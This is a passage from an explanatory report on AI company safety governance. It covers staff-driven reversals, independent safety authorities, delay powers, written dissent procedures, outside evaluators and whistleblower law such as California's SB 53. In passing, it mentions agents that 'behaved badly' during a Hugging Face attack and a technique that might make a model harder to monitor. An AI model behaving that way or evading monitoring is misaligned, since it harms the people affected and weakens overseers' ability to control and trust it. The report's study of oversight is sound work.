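| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less |

OpenAI has the highest score in the second column because of its Safety Advisory Group, but loses half the points because leadership can decide without the group. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Companies have already written most of these commitments, so the low scores aren't due to a lack of known solutions. The scores don't measure whether such commitments change behavior.

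### When staff did change a decision

The clearest reversals on record followed publicity. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google then announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. The DeepMind letter in 2024, on a similar subject, apparently achieved nothing. That protest was smaller and reached the press only after three months, whereas the Maven protest was public from early on.

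In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and OpenAI quickly released former employees from the agreements. Kokotajlo's refusal, the leaked documents and a week of bad headlines all contributed to the reversal.

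In the cases above, staff changed a contract and an employment rule. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is a better example for model releases, because the head of safety systems explained that the model hadn't met the company's standards. She could cite test results and an existing standard, which most people with a concern can't do. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether product managers resisted, so it isn't clear how much influence the decision required.

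Staff don't always push for caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman returned within five days. This may be the most powerful intervention by employees in any lab's history, and it reversed a decision by the only body with formal authority over the chief executive. Some signers probably feared for the company and others for their shares, which were about to become easier to sell.

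### Arrangements that don't depend on the leader's frame

A lab can try to make warnings effective whether its chief executive is talking about threats or opportunities. One way is to have safety staff report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. After the loss of *Columbia*, investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority that would control waivers and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer makes decisions or challenges them. An officer who had to both approve launches and object to them would have the conflict of interest that a separate reporting line is meant to remove.

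Separating safety staff from the product team has drawbacks. They hear about problems later, and engineers may treat them as police. OpenAI's 2023 board was about as independent as an overseer can be, but it still had to reverse its decision to fire Sam Altman, partly because employees didn't trust the board or understand its reasons.

Safety staff could also have the power to delay a release for a fixed period without anyone's permission, but some of the delays would be false alarms. Suppose a lab has 20 releases a year, 2 of them with a serious flaw, and safety staff delay 80% of the flawed releases and 10% of the sound ones. They will delay an average of 1.6 flawed and 1.8 sound releases a year, so more than half of the delays will be false alarms. If each delay costs $100 million, the total is $340 million a year. The delays are worth that cost if each flaw they catch would have done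 more than about $213 million of damage, and if the extra time is enough to find and fix it.

That may be worthwhile for society but not for the lab, since outsiders would suffer much of the damage. A lab that counted only its own losses might take the power away after two or three false alarms. Staff may also be afraid to use it, and at NASA any employee's right to stop an operation existed mainly on paper.

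Written replies to objections take less effort. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews before a senior manager answers in writing. The manager then has to sign their name to the reasons for going ahead. OpenAI already has to record why it considers a remaining risk acceptable, but that record doesn't necessarily answer the engineer who disagrees.

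There is little evidence on how often such procedures change a decision, and they can become a formality in which managers answer every objection with the same paragraph. Lawyers may also dislike them, because a written warning followed by a weak reply would be valuable evidence in a lawsuit. Emails between OpenAI's founders have already appeared in court. The possibility of having their replies used as evidence might make managers more careful about the decision, or only about what they write down.

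Outside evaluators can raise an alarm without worrying about promotion. Following Anthropic, Altman promised on 12 September to give them ongoing access like that of employees. The best argument for such access is the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, from which the public learned how large the Hugging Face attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. But METR and Redwood called their investigation "brief", and OpenAI chose which week they examined. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In the 2025 assessment, all 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

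Evaluators with more access can leak more. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its methods, and leaks can also damage safety work. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra that might make the model harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source, and say the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit such techniques. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would take little effort and would help both honest researchers and a company that wants to punish a real leak.

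Legal protection for whistleblowers is supposed to help when internal warnings fail. In a study of fraud at large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that 82% of the named employees who exposed it said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Payment may therefore work better than protection alone, although healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways.

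California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, an employee needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The burden of proof then shifts to the company, whereas at Thiokol it fell on the engineers. The company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons.

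But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices an odd cyber result may not qualify. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not conversations with METR or a journalist. The law also defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A researcher with one unclear test result may struggle to show reasonable cause to fear harm on that scale.

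Broader protection for whistleblowers has supporters. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the OpenAI firings show the danger of leaving safety to the companies. In October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The objection is that broad protection would also cover someone who leaks trade secrets and calls it a safety concern. A confidential channel to a regulator with technical staff would mostly answer that objection, but only if the regulator acts faster than the agency that received David Lochridge's complaint about OceanGate.
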